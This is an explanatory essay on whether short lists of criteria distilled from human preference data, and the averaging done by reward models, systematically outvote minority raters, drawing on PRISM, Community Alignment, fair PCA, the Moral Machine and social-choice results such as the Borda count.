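The closest thing to a real test is an experiment by Findeis and colleagues, who distilled separate lists of criteria for two groups of PRISM raters. PRISM's creators had noticed that raters born in one region (Group A) ranked the language model Mistral-7b unusually high, and that raters born in another (Group B) ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. Findeis and colleagues took 30 comparisons in which Group A had preferred Mistral-7b to another model, and 80 in which Group B had rejected Llama-2-7b. They distilled five criteria from each set and had GPT-4o judge both sets by each list. The table shows average reconstruction accuracy over six runs.

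| Judge's instructions | Group A's 30 comparisons | Group B's 80 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The group's own list | 77.2% | 61.5% |
| No list | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| The other group's list | 50.0% | 37.9% |

Each group's own list worked best and the other group's list worked worst. The judge had instructions to choose at random when no criterion applied, so an irrelevant list would score about 50%, as Group B's list did in Group A's column (50.0%). But Group A's list scored 37.9% in Group B's column, which is below chance and suggests that it contradicted many of Group B's choices.

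The contents of the lists fit this reading. Group A's lists consist almost entirely of demands for concise, relevant answers, while Group B's are more varied and often include demands for more detail. Across all of PRISM, the criterion "is more concise and structured" matched only 42.7% of the choices it applied to, so it would have been left out of a list distilled from the whole dataset. This is the best real example of a criterion that the majority would outvote, although it concerns style more than values.

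The samples are very small. Group A's own list beat the judge with no list by fewer than six comparisons out of 30, and Group B's own list beat it by three or four out of 80. Group B's own list scored from 55.0% to 67.5% in individual runs, so at least one version did worse than no list.

Findeis and colleagues also used no separate test set, and measured how well each list fitted the comparisons that had produced it. They consider this acceptable for explaining a dataset, but it inflates the score of the group's own list. When Clifford and colleagues used criteria from the original method, an LLM judge's accuracy fell from 66.4% on the comparisons used to build the lists to 64.5% on new ones. The accuracy of a simple majority vote among the criteria fell from 69.5% to 60.7%. Each of those lists came from at least 520 comparisons, and a list made from 30 can more easily fit chance patterns.

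The way the comparisons were selected could explain the 37.9%. Group A's set contains only comparisons that Mistral-7b won, and Group B's contains only comparisons that Llama-2-7b lost. The lists may therefore describe what sets those two models apart from their rivals, and reveal little about what the groups want in general. Overfitting cannot easily explain the figure, because a list that fit only chance patterns in one group's choices should score near 50% on the other group's.

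The same paper describes a smaller experiment with two Chatbot Arena users, whom Findeis and colleagues chose because their preferences differed. User A had made 12 judgments and User B nine, and each received a list of three criteria. Converted from percentages into judgments, the average results were:

| Judge's instructions | User A's 12 judgments | User B's 9 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own list | 11.2 correct | 8.5 correct |
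| No list | 10.0 correct | 8.0 correct |
| The other user's list | 10.0 correct | 7.2 correct |

The gaps amount to about one judgment, and again there was no separate test set. Many of the criteria also reflect what the users happened to ask about. User A's lists include giving context about the word "plagiarism" and getting the history of the Beatles right, while User B's include keeping a story dark and ominous. A criterion about the Beatles doesn't help judge a horror story, regardless of what the two users value.

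These experiments make it plausible that a list distilled from one group can fail another. They do not test the most important case for a universal list, because Findeis and colleagues never distilled one list from both groups together and measured which group lost more.

### A parallel in statistics

Researchers have measured this kind of uneven loss much more precisely for a different sort of compression, principal component analysis (PCA). PCA is a standard method for describing data with fewer numbers. It finds the few directions along which the whole dataset varies most and discards the rest. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original data and the compressed version.

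In *The Price of Fair PCA* (2018), Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues compressed photographs of faces, each with 1,764 pixels, and found a higher average error for women than for men. When they reduced the photographs to 20 dimensions, the gap was up to about 10% of the total error. Women still had the higher error when both sexes were sampled with equal probability, so balancing the data does not guarantee equal error.

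An invented example shows how this can happen. Two groups of equal size each vary along a single direction, and the two directions are unrelated. The variance is 1.1 for the first group and 1.0 for the second, and only one dimension can be kept. PCA keeps the direction with the larger variance, which preserves all of the first group's variance and none of the second's. A direction in between would preserve a variance of 0.52 for each group, and the total would fall only from 1.1 to 1.05, about 5%.

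Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues (2019) use a similar case in *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness* to show that PCA can also be unstable. When the two variances are nearly equal, a new sample from the same population can change which group PCA ignores.

*The Price of Fair PCA* defines a group's loss as its error under the shared compression minus its error under the best compression for that group alone. The paper's remedy, Fair PCA, minimizes the larger of the two groups' average losses, and Samadi and colleagues prove that the two losses are then equal. Their algorithm needs at most one extra dimension to match the best d-dimensional fair solution for two groups, and at most k − 1 extra dimensions for k groups.

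Tantipongpipat and colleagues later reduced the number of extra dimensions to √(2k + ¼) − 3/2, rounded down, where k is the number of groups. That comes to none for two groups, one for three and three for ten. In the photographs, the repair lowered the loss for women but raised it for men.

Developers cut lists of criteria to different lengths, so it would also help if a list were fair at every length. *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025) achieves something like this for numerical data by adding dimensions one by one. On a dataset about criminal defendants, its method kept the added loss equal between two groups at every step below eight dimensions.

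Lists of criteria are only partly analogous to PCA. PCA can choose a direction between two others, but there may be no sensible sentence halfway between "give firm moral guidance" and "lay out the options without taking sides". Also, none of these theorems limits how many extra criteria a fair list would need.

Adding a criterion works like adding a dimension when the missing criterion is rare. Adding "draw on the user's faith" to the invented list restores the devout raters' 10 points without affecting the other raters, because it never applies to their comparisons. But if "give firm moral guidance" is added next to its opposite, the judge has two contradictory instructions for the same 200 comparisons and will disagree with some of the raters whichever one it follows.

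## How far do people's criteria really differ?

A short list of criteria can erase differences in what people want only if those differences exist, and recorded disagreement is not reliable evidence that they do. Two raters may choose different answers because they want different things, or because one of them was tired.

### Error or value

The most direct check is to ask the same people twice. If the 70–30 split over the grieving user reflects settled preferences, everyone will choose the same answer both times. If it comes from identical raters who each choose the secular answer 70% of the time, only 58% will repeat their choice (0.7² + 0.3²).

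Few preference datasets contain such repeats, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found some in two of them, where most ratings were fairly stable but a good many were not. In PRISM, raters score answers on a slider from 1 to 100. The same person scored two identical or nearly identical exchanges in 683 cases, and the scores were at least 15 points apart in 20% of them. In PluriHarms, raters score how harmful a prompt is. The same person scored two differently worded prompts with the same meaning in 281 cases, and the scores were more than 15 points apart in 29% of them. One rater gave the maximum score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

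Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had scored an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as "non-attitudes", meaning the rater had no real preference. One person, for example, scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed another 14 cases to preferences that people construct on the spot. One rater gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another. A criterion extracted from the "Hello" scores would describe nobody's values, whereas the Kanye West scores seem to reflect real considerations that the rater weighed differently each time.

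Removing inconsistent raters changes the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm scores may be arithmetic, since someone who scores nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent. A filter for consistency could therefore remove permissive raters along with careless ones. It would not single out a demographic group, though, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

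Raters can also be consistent in their own ratings but interpret a criterion differently from one another. "Helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Repeated ratings can't reveal this difference, because each person will give the same rating every time, but written reasons can if raters supply them. When one rater writes that an answer "gave me real steps" and another that it "made me feel heard", the developer learns that they were applying different criteria under the same name.

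Disagreement that lines up with nationality or religion is unlikely to be random error, but it can come from the way people use a rating scale. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha et al., 2025) cites research in which Chinese and Japanese raters favoured the midpoint of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. A difference between two countries' average scores may therefore reflect scoring habits more than values. Asking people to choose between two answers avoids this particular problem.

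Researchers treated most disagreement as error until fairly recently. *Dealing with Disagreements*, an influential paper by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), trained a single model to predict each rater's labels separately instead of the majority label. On seven yes-or-no tasks about hate speech and emotion, it did as well as or better than a model trained on the majority's labels, so keeping the dissenting labels did not reduce accuracy.

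In 2023 Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues released DICES, a dataset for studying how different people judge the safety of chatbot conversations. Each conversation has an unusually large number of ratings, 81 on average in the version used by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. With that many ratings, researchers can distinguish a conversation that split its raters 75 to 6 from one that split them 45 to 36, even though both would get the same majority label.

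Later work provides stronger evidence that much of the disagreement is systematic. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict how individual Americans would rate texts in five datasets. Models that had seen examples of a person's own ratings did much better than models that had seen only the texts. If disagreement were mostly carelessness, those examples would have helped little. However, the models might have learned a person's habits, such as scoring everything harshly, rather than their values.

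### When people accept more than one answer

Forcing people to choose one answer can also make them appear to disagree more than they do. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, participants approved more than one of the three answers in 225 of 321 cases (70%), so two people with different favourites may still approve of each other's choice.

Choosing a single winner for each prompt hides answers that most raters accepted. Answers A, B and C received similar numbers of approvals in total (212, 220 and 193), but A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on only 14. Some of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties, because 44 of the 107 prompts had no unique winner.

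The number of hidden answers was about what random approvals would produce. In a stricter test, all three judges approved at least two answers on 21.5% of the 107 prompts. Random approvals at the same overall rate would give about 18%, and with so few prompts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The participants' written reasons are more informative than the counts. One prompt concerned a village proverb that a listener might take as an insult. The winning answer gave practical advice. The discarded answer explained the proverb as a gentle cultural invitation, and two of the three judges accepted it. Another prompt asked about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. Judges liked the discarded answer because it weighed moral principle against career obligations. Recording only the winning answers would lose these recognisable criteria.

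How much anyone loses is less clear. Chua and colleagues give four examples of hidden answers, and in all four, all three judges also accepted the answer that won. The loss is more serious when a minority rejects the winning answer, and a count of widely accepted runners-up does not measure that loss.

### Agreement on facts, disagreement on values

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) shows more directly which criteria people share. The researchers surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and 1,396 of them then had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each participant was asked for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant scored every reply.

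Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16, so most people rated them highly. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54, with a standard deviation of 26. People therefore disagreed about whether a model should share their values at all.

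When participants described in their own words how an AI should behave, common themes included factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness. But what they said they wanted correlated only weakly with the qualities they later credited in their favourite answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topic, the models or the task design may explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a survey of general principles can produce a list that looks inclusive, but it is a poor substitute for observing what people choose.

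Kirk and colleagues found that raters disagreed about answers even within groups of near-identical prompts, so differences in topic alone cannot account for the disagreement. One such group came from participants asking whether God exists, including seven who were religious and seven who were irreligious.

No model satisfied everyone. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being the favourite when it appeared alongside three others. The 25% expected from random choice is much lower, which suggests a good deal of shared taste, but participants still preferred another model more than half of the time.

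PRISM has its own limits. Its participants all spoke English, worked through the same online platform, and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The models were also told to answer in 50 words or fewer, which left little room for values to show.

### Variation within countries

Zhang and colleagues gave their 15,000 survey participants answers that differed more clearly. For each prompt, three of the four answers came from a hand-edited set, with one at each end of a scale of values and one balanced between them. The researchers used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression.

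In all five countries, the largest group of participants clustered around the balanced answers, but substantial numbers leaned towards each combination of values. People therefore differed within countries as well as between them. By contrast, the 21 language models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side and matched only 41% of the participants' scores.

Some of that spread must be due to chance. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 prompts, and 70% of the prompts concerned these two scales. If those prompts were split evenly between the two scales, a participant's position on each is based on about seven choices. With answers scored 0, 0.5 and 1, people choosing at random would also cluster around 0.5, and about a third of them would be more than 0.15 away from it. Researchers need more choices from each person to distinguish stable preferences from chance.

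After the survey, Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters from the same five countries, with a median of 67 per rater. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained 44% of their choices in writing.

### Which criteria people contest

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used Community Alignment and six other datasets to find which criteria raters share. The method converts the two answers in each comparison into vectors and subtracts one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes the difference using an average of four out of 32 learned features, and a language model puts each feature into words, such as "uses emojis". A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after controlling for length.

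The features account for about two-thirds of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing, so they miss some of what drives people's choices. But they do seem to capture reasons people recognise. In a sample of 5,000 comparisons from Community Alignment, 60% of the raters' written explanations matched at least one of the four features the method had detected, compared with 33% for four features picked at random from the rest.

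Across the datasets, raters preferred direct, relevant answers and clear formatting. Other preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset. Chatbot Arena's users strongly disliked refusals, while HH-RLHF's raters preferred answers that deflected unethical requests.

These reversals may reflect differences in setting rather than in people's values. Someone may enjoy a joke on Reddit and find the same joke irritating from an assistant. The datasets also contain different prompts and pairs of answers, so comparing them does not separate the effect of setting from that of population. A criterion distilled from one dataset may fail on another even if the same people supplied the preferences in both.

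Comparing raters within Community Alignment is more informative. Movva and colleagues estimated how strongly each feature affected the average rater and how much that effect varied from person to person. Their model separates this variation from the noise in each rater's limited data, which a simple count of choices does not do. The table shows the five features on which raters varied most. A negative average means raters tended to reject answers with the feature. Assuming that raters' preferences are normally distributed, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters went against the average on the first feature. The other percentages follow from their figures under the same assumption.

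| The answer... | Average effect | Spread between raters | Raters who lean the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| uses free prose instead of an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | about 13% |
| offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | about 11% |
| emphasises environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | about 10% |
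| gives practical suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | about 4% |

The most contested feature by far is formatting, which seems unlikely to reflect a deep conflict of values. But the feature about spiritual reflections is close to the case of the grieving believer. A judge following a list distilled from all these raters would probably prefer practical details, while perhaps one rater in nine would lean the other way. Many of those raters may lean only slightly, since the estimate describes the direction of a preference, not its strength.

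The sustainability row shows how easily a developer could misread such a feature. About 75% of the raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment would be surprising. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. The raters were rejecting responses that went off topic. If a distillation method turned their choices into "avoid mentioning sustainability", the criterion would misrepresent the majority as well as the minority.

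Some apparently sensitive features hardly divided raters. For example, a culturally specific framing made little difference on average, and its effect varied little between raters. This is weaker evidence of cultural agreement than it seems, because Movva and colleagues removed non-English conversations, which excluded about two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment.

### Agreement on names, priorities and applications

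Older research found that people in different nations rank values in a very similar order on average. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared rankings of ten broad values. The data came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, along with schoolteachers from 56 nations and university students from 54. Benevolence (caring for people close to you), self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) usually ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation usually ranked lowest.

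The similarity between nations would help anyone who hopes to write a universal list, since the first few entries would be welcome almost everywhere. But it would also put the devout raters at a disadvantage. Tradition, which in Schwartz's scheme includes religious devotion, is near the bottom of the shared ranking, so a short list based on that ranking would leave it out.

Similar averages can also hide disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an invented example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people favour an option, and in the other 20% do, so the population as a whole is evenly split. A model that swapped the two groups' views would still reproduce the even split but would be badly wrong about both groups.

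The Moral Machine experiment found a similar mix of agreement and difference on a much more specific question. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But countries formed three broad clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. For example, the preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern one.

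The visitors chose to take part and were not representative of their countries, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The pattern is still informative, because the clusters mostly agreed on the direction of each preference but differed in its strength, which matters when two preferences conflict. For example, people who all prefer to save the young and to save more lives may disagree about whether a car should save two elderly people or one child. Researchers later used these data to build averaged models of the voters, which resolve such conflicts with one set of weights.

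People can agree on a criterion's name and still disagree about its priority or how to apply it. Almost everyone may accept "be respectful", for example, but some might put respect ahead of frankness while others would not. They might also disagree about what counts as respectful, since one person may find it respectful to mention God to a mourner and another may find it presumptuous.

People in the same country can disagree intensely about which values matter most. Oh and colleagues discuss ChatGPT's tendency to frame gun control around individual liberty, a position often regarded as typically American. Yet many Americans put public safety first. Few people on either side would say that liberty or safety has no value, so they would accept a list containing both and still disagree about which should come first.

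People apply criteria differently even when the subject seems clear. Oh and colleagues cite a study of raters in the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, who disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech. They also note that in Korea, a professional email to a superior often begins with a remark about the season or the weather. A Korean reader and an American reader might both want an email to be "polite and professional", but the American might see the opening as padding. An LLM judge applying that criterion has to use somebody's idea of what is polite.

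The shorter a list of criteria is, the more it must rely on broad names, which are what people agree on most. Raters may therefore approve of a finished list and still reject many of the judgments made with it.

### What demographic labels can predict

The evidence suggests that people's criteria follow their nationality, age or religion only loosely, so a developer who recruited enough people from each group and distilled a list of criteria for each would only partly protect minorities. Wang and colleagues examined three datasets in which many people judged whether the same texts were offensive or unsafe. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same text. In DICES, one of the three datasets, the maximum was 1.7%.

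Two people from the same demographic group were also hardly more likely to agree than two people from different groups. The largest gap was 3.1 percentage points, and overall agreement ranged from 63% to 71%. When Wang and colleagues gave language models a rater's demographics, predictions of that rater's judgments barely improved and sometimes got slightly worse. Demographics were more useful for predicting the average judgment of many raters, because individual quirks tend to cancel out.

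The same is true of some political attitudes. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) analysed the General Social Survey, a large American survey, and found that people's political views explained about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles and only 1.5% in their confidence in banks. Language models playing the part of respondents exaggerated both links, to more than 60% in some cases. Any method that replaces real raters with invented personas therefore needs caution, since a persona labelled "conservative" may be much more predictable than an actual conservative.

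Group membership can predict a group's average preferences better than those of any one member. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 models in conversations on topics of their choice. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups.

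Most people who worry about minority values don't think first of age, and developers who checked only nationality and ethnicity would have missed the differences between age groups. But rankings can exaggerate small differences, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Petrova and colleagues also work for Prolific, which recruits raters for studies like this one and stands to gain if developers decide they need demographically balanced samples.

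Demographics can influence the topics people raise as well as the answers they prefer. In PRISM, older participants talked more about elections and travel, and participants born in the United States asked about abortion more often than those from any other region. Kirk and colleagues tested many links between identity and topic, and 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. A criterion about abortion would therefore have lower coverage in a sample with fewer Americans, even if everyone held the same views on how a chatbot should discuss it.

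Kirk and colleagues also simulated what can happen when one group chooses a model for everybody. Groups of 100 participants picked the model they had rated highest on average, and the researchers checked how well it suited other people. Models picked by all-white groups seemed to suit the population as a whole better than models picked by representative groups, but they suited non-white participants worse. The simulation concerned the choice of a model rather than a list of criteria, but it showed real people being served worse while the overall figure rose, as the devout raters were in the invented example.

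It would be a mistake, then, to read the low percentages as proof that groups hardly differ. For a yes-or-no judgment, the share of variation that membership of a group explains is:

w(1 − w)d² / (p(1 − p))

Here w is the group's share of the raters, d is the gap between the group's rate of saying yes and everyone else's, and p is the overall rate of saying yes. Suppose two groups of equal size have opposite majorities on a question, each splitting 62% to 38%. Group membership then explains only about 6% of the variation in answers. It also explains about 6% if a group makes up 3% of the raters and says yes 80% of the time, while everyone else says yes 20% of the time. A statistic of this kind can therefore be very small even when a small group disagrees sharply with everyone else.

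Not every minority of opinion matches a demographic group. The 18% of Community Alignment raters who prefer paragraphs to lists do not obviously correspond to a nationality or a religion. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites earlier research showing that individual raters often differ from one another more than demographic groups do. A breakdown by age, sex and country may therefore average out such minorities. Grouping raters by their choices instead requires many judgments from each person and a record of who made them. Community Alignment and PRISM include that record, but the public release of HH-RLHF does not identify its raters, so nobody can use it to check whether the same people lost every time.

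## If people share criteria but weigh them differently, what does averaging do?

Averaging can make a minority lose every time, even when everyone accepts the same criteria. Suppose all raters agree that a reply to the grieving user should be practical and should draw on the user's faith. Seventy percent of them give these two criteria weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other 30% give them weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The average weights are:

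practicality: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55

faith: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45

When one reply is practical but secular and the other is religious but impractical, the practical one always wins, by 0.55 to 0.45. The 30% therefore never get the reply they prefer, even though both of their criteria are on the list.

The minority does better when replies can meet each criterion to different degrees. If a practical reply scores one point higher on practicality and a religious reply scores x points higher on faith, the majority prefers the religious reply when x exceeds 2.33 (0.7/0.3), and the minority prefers it when x exceeds 0.25 (0.2/0.8). The average weights favour it when x exceeds 1.22 (0.55/0.45), so they select the minority's preferred reply over the majority's when x is between 1.22 and 2.33. How often the minority loses therefore depends on the replies being compared as well as the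 weights.

Real evaluators seem to weigh shared criteria differently. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) studies reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, who rate each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation before giving it an overall score. Kitch and Shah estimated how reviewers typically combine the three ratings into an overall score, then measured how far each review departed from this pattern. Using a simplified model of the conference, they estimate that nearly 16% of decisions would change without these departures. They call the departures a bias, which makes sense when a paper's acceptance depends on which reviewers it happens to get. But correcting them would also remove a considered minority view about what makes research good.

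Weights cannot describe everyone's values either. Kitch and Shah cite interviews about who should receive donated kidneys, in which half of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot express. Similarly, a devout rater might reject any reply that mocks religion, however practical it is, but averaging would treat the mockery as only a disadvantage to weigh against the reply's practicality.

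### Averaging 1.3 million people

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, averaged the weights of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, who had made 18 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. They described each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of people involved and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. They estimated a weight for every feature from each visitor's choices, then took the mean across visitors. In an emergency, the car would score its options with the mean weights and choose the one with the highest score.

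Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the models partly for speed, since a car cannot consult 1.3 million models in a split second. They also expected averaging to cancel out much of the noise from careless answers. This matters because they had to estimate 23 weights for each visitor from only about 14 choices.

To test the averaged model, they compared its decisions with a simulated vote among the visitors' individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. This shows that averaging approximates a vote well, but the agreement rates don't measure how many visitors would accept the outcome. In the example of the grieving user, the average weights match the majority vote on every all-or-nothing comparison, and 30% of the raters are outvoted each time.

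Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, once a single model of this kind represents everybody, all the common voting rules choose the same option, apart from ties. This makes the car's decision easy to compute, but it also means that switching to a voting rule more favorable to minorities would not help at that stage, because the averaging has already removed the disagreement.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what this method does to a minority. They imagine two groups, each with identical members who report their weights truthfully. Each group's weights form an arrow, and all arrows have the same length so that nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers. The difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction. The minority's share of the disputes is then:

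share won = (angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority)

The table shows this formula's results for minorities of two sizes. The 12% minority is the same size as the group of devout raters in the earlier invented dataset.

| Angle between the groups | Comparisons they dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 12% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
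| 30° | 17% | 29.6% | 11.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 2.9% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% | 0.9% |

When two groups' weights are averaged, the minority always wins a smaller share of their disagreements than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups' weights diverge. When the weights are nearly opposite, the minority's weights cancel part of the majority's but hardly change how the average ranks the options.

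Sharing criteria limits this harm. If both groups give every criterion a positive weight, the angle between their weightings cannot exceed 90°, so a 30% minority wins at least a quarter of the disputes. In the example of the grieving user, the angle is about 53° and the minority wins about 29%. The very low figures arise only when one group counts a feature in an answer's favour and the other counts it against, as with "give firm moral guidance". But all of these figures depend on the assumption that the differences between options are spread evenly. If every comparison is between a purely practical reply and a purely religious one, the minority still loses every dispute.

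Feffer and colleagues also consider groups that misreport their weights to gain influence. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches its own true weights. Whenever the reports settle where neither group can gain by changing its own, the majority wins every dispute. Misreporting this way requires knowing roughly where the average lies and how big the groups are. Paid raters rarely know either, so the result is probably more relevant to public consultations than to ordinary preference data.

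Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean lets the majority win every dispute, even when everyone reports their weights truthfully. Using the weights of one randomly chosen person gives a 30% minority a 30% chance of deciding, but then one person's values apply to everybody.

### What a single reward model computes

Developers who train a reward model do not average anyone's weights explicitly, but they still combine the raters' preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the resulting scores rank answers by their Borda count, named after the 18th-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers:

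Borda(a) = average, over the other answers b, of P(a preferred to b)

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula adjusts each answer's score until the model predicts as many wins for that answer as it actually had, so answers that win more often get higher scores. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and the model can give any answer any score.

A Borda count can favour a minority. Suppose raters rank three replies to the grieving user: a secular one, one that gently mentions faith, and one that is a full prayer. Sixty percent rank them in that order. The other 40% like the gentle mention best, then the prayer, then the secular reply.

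| Reply | Preferred to the secular reply | Preferred to the gentle mention | Preferred to the prayer | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle mention | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Prayer | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The secular reply would win a majority vote against either of the others. But the gentle mention has the highest Borda count, because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and note the classic criticism that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

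This protection is fragile. With these rankings, the gentle mention wins only if the minority makes up more than a third of the raters and the prayer is among the replies. Without the prayer, the secular reply beats the gentle mention by 60% to 40%. Many developers also replace the raters' split with the majority's choice before training the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this amounts to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests each reply wins. Under that rule, the secular reply comes first.

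Near-copies can also change the winner. Suppose the chatbot produces four almost identical secular replies, one gentle mention and one prayer. If the copies count as tied with one another, each secular reply has a Borda count of 54% and the gentle mention has 52%. The secular reply now wins, although no rater has changed their mind. This is a realistic risk, since Zhang and colleagues found that language models rarely offer answers that lean towards traditional values. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

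A choice between two answers also doesn't show how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

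Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which learns a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The example of the grieving user shows why this could help. The purely practical reply is worth 0.7 to 70% of raters and 0.2 to the other 30%, so its average is 0.55. A reply that is half as practical and half as religious as it could be is worth 0.5 to everyone. A reward model that outputs only averages would score the practical reply higher. A developer who could see both distributions might choose the mixed reply, because no rater values it as low as 0.2.

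In their main experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues combined data from raters who judged helpfulness with data from raters who judged harmlessness. Their method detected the conflict between the two sets of instructions. Penalizing answers with widely spread scores also made the model much less likely to prefer answers to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. It is harder to say whether the method can detect a cultural minority, because nobody tells raters from a minority which standard to apply.

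The data may not contain enough information to distinguish indifference from disagreement. As Halpern and colleagues explain, if each rater makes only one comparison, an even split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two groups strongly disagree. Under some conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell these cases apart. Response times may also indicate how strongly people feel.

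### What the axioms do and do not guarantee

Social choice theorists often judge an aggregation rule by axioms, which are properties that any good rule should arguably have. One axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the collective ranking of two options not depend on what people think of a third. The Borda count violates it, as the prayer example shows.

*Interpreting the Will of the People* (Ambuehl and Bernheim, 2021) discusses the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the best-known result on the limits of rules for combining people's rankings. With three or more options, no such rule can make the group's ranking of any two options depend only on how people rank those two, while also meeting a few other basic requirements, such as respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one person dictate the result. The theorem does not imply that minorities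 must lose, and it does not cover methods that measure and compare how strongly people feel, or chatbots that give different users different answers.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test reward models against two other axioms in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it does so.

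Ge and colleagues prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry formula can violate both axioms when the reward model is linear, meaning that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Real reward models are more complex, but their last layer often works this way. If the model could give each answer any score, it would satisfy Pareto optimality.

A model fitted to raters' comparisons can get a preference backwards even when every rater shares it. Ge and colleagues construct an example in which everyone prefers one answer to a near-copy of it, but for different reasons. The larger group prefers it because it is slightly better on the second feature, and the smaller group because it has slightly less of the first feature, which they dislike. The model has to use one set of weights for all the comparisons, and those weights give a higher score for the first feature, which the larger group likes.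 The weight on the second feature is too small to make up for the preferred answer having less of the first, so that answer gets the lower score.

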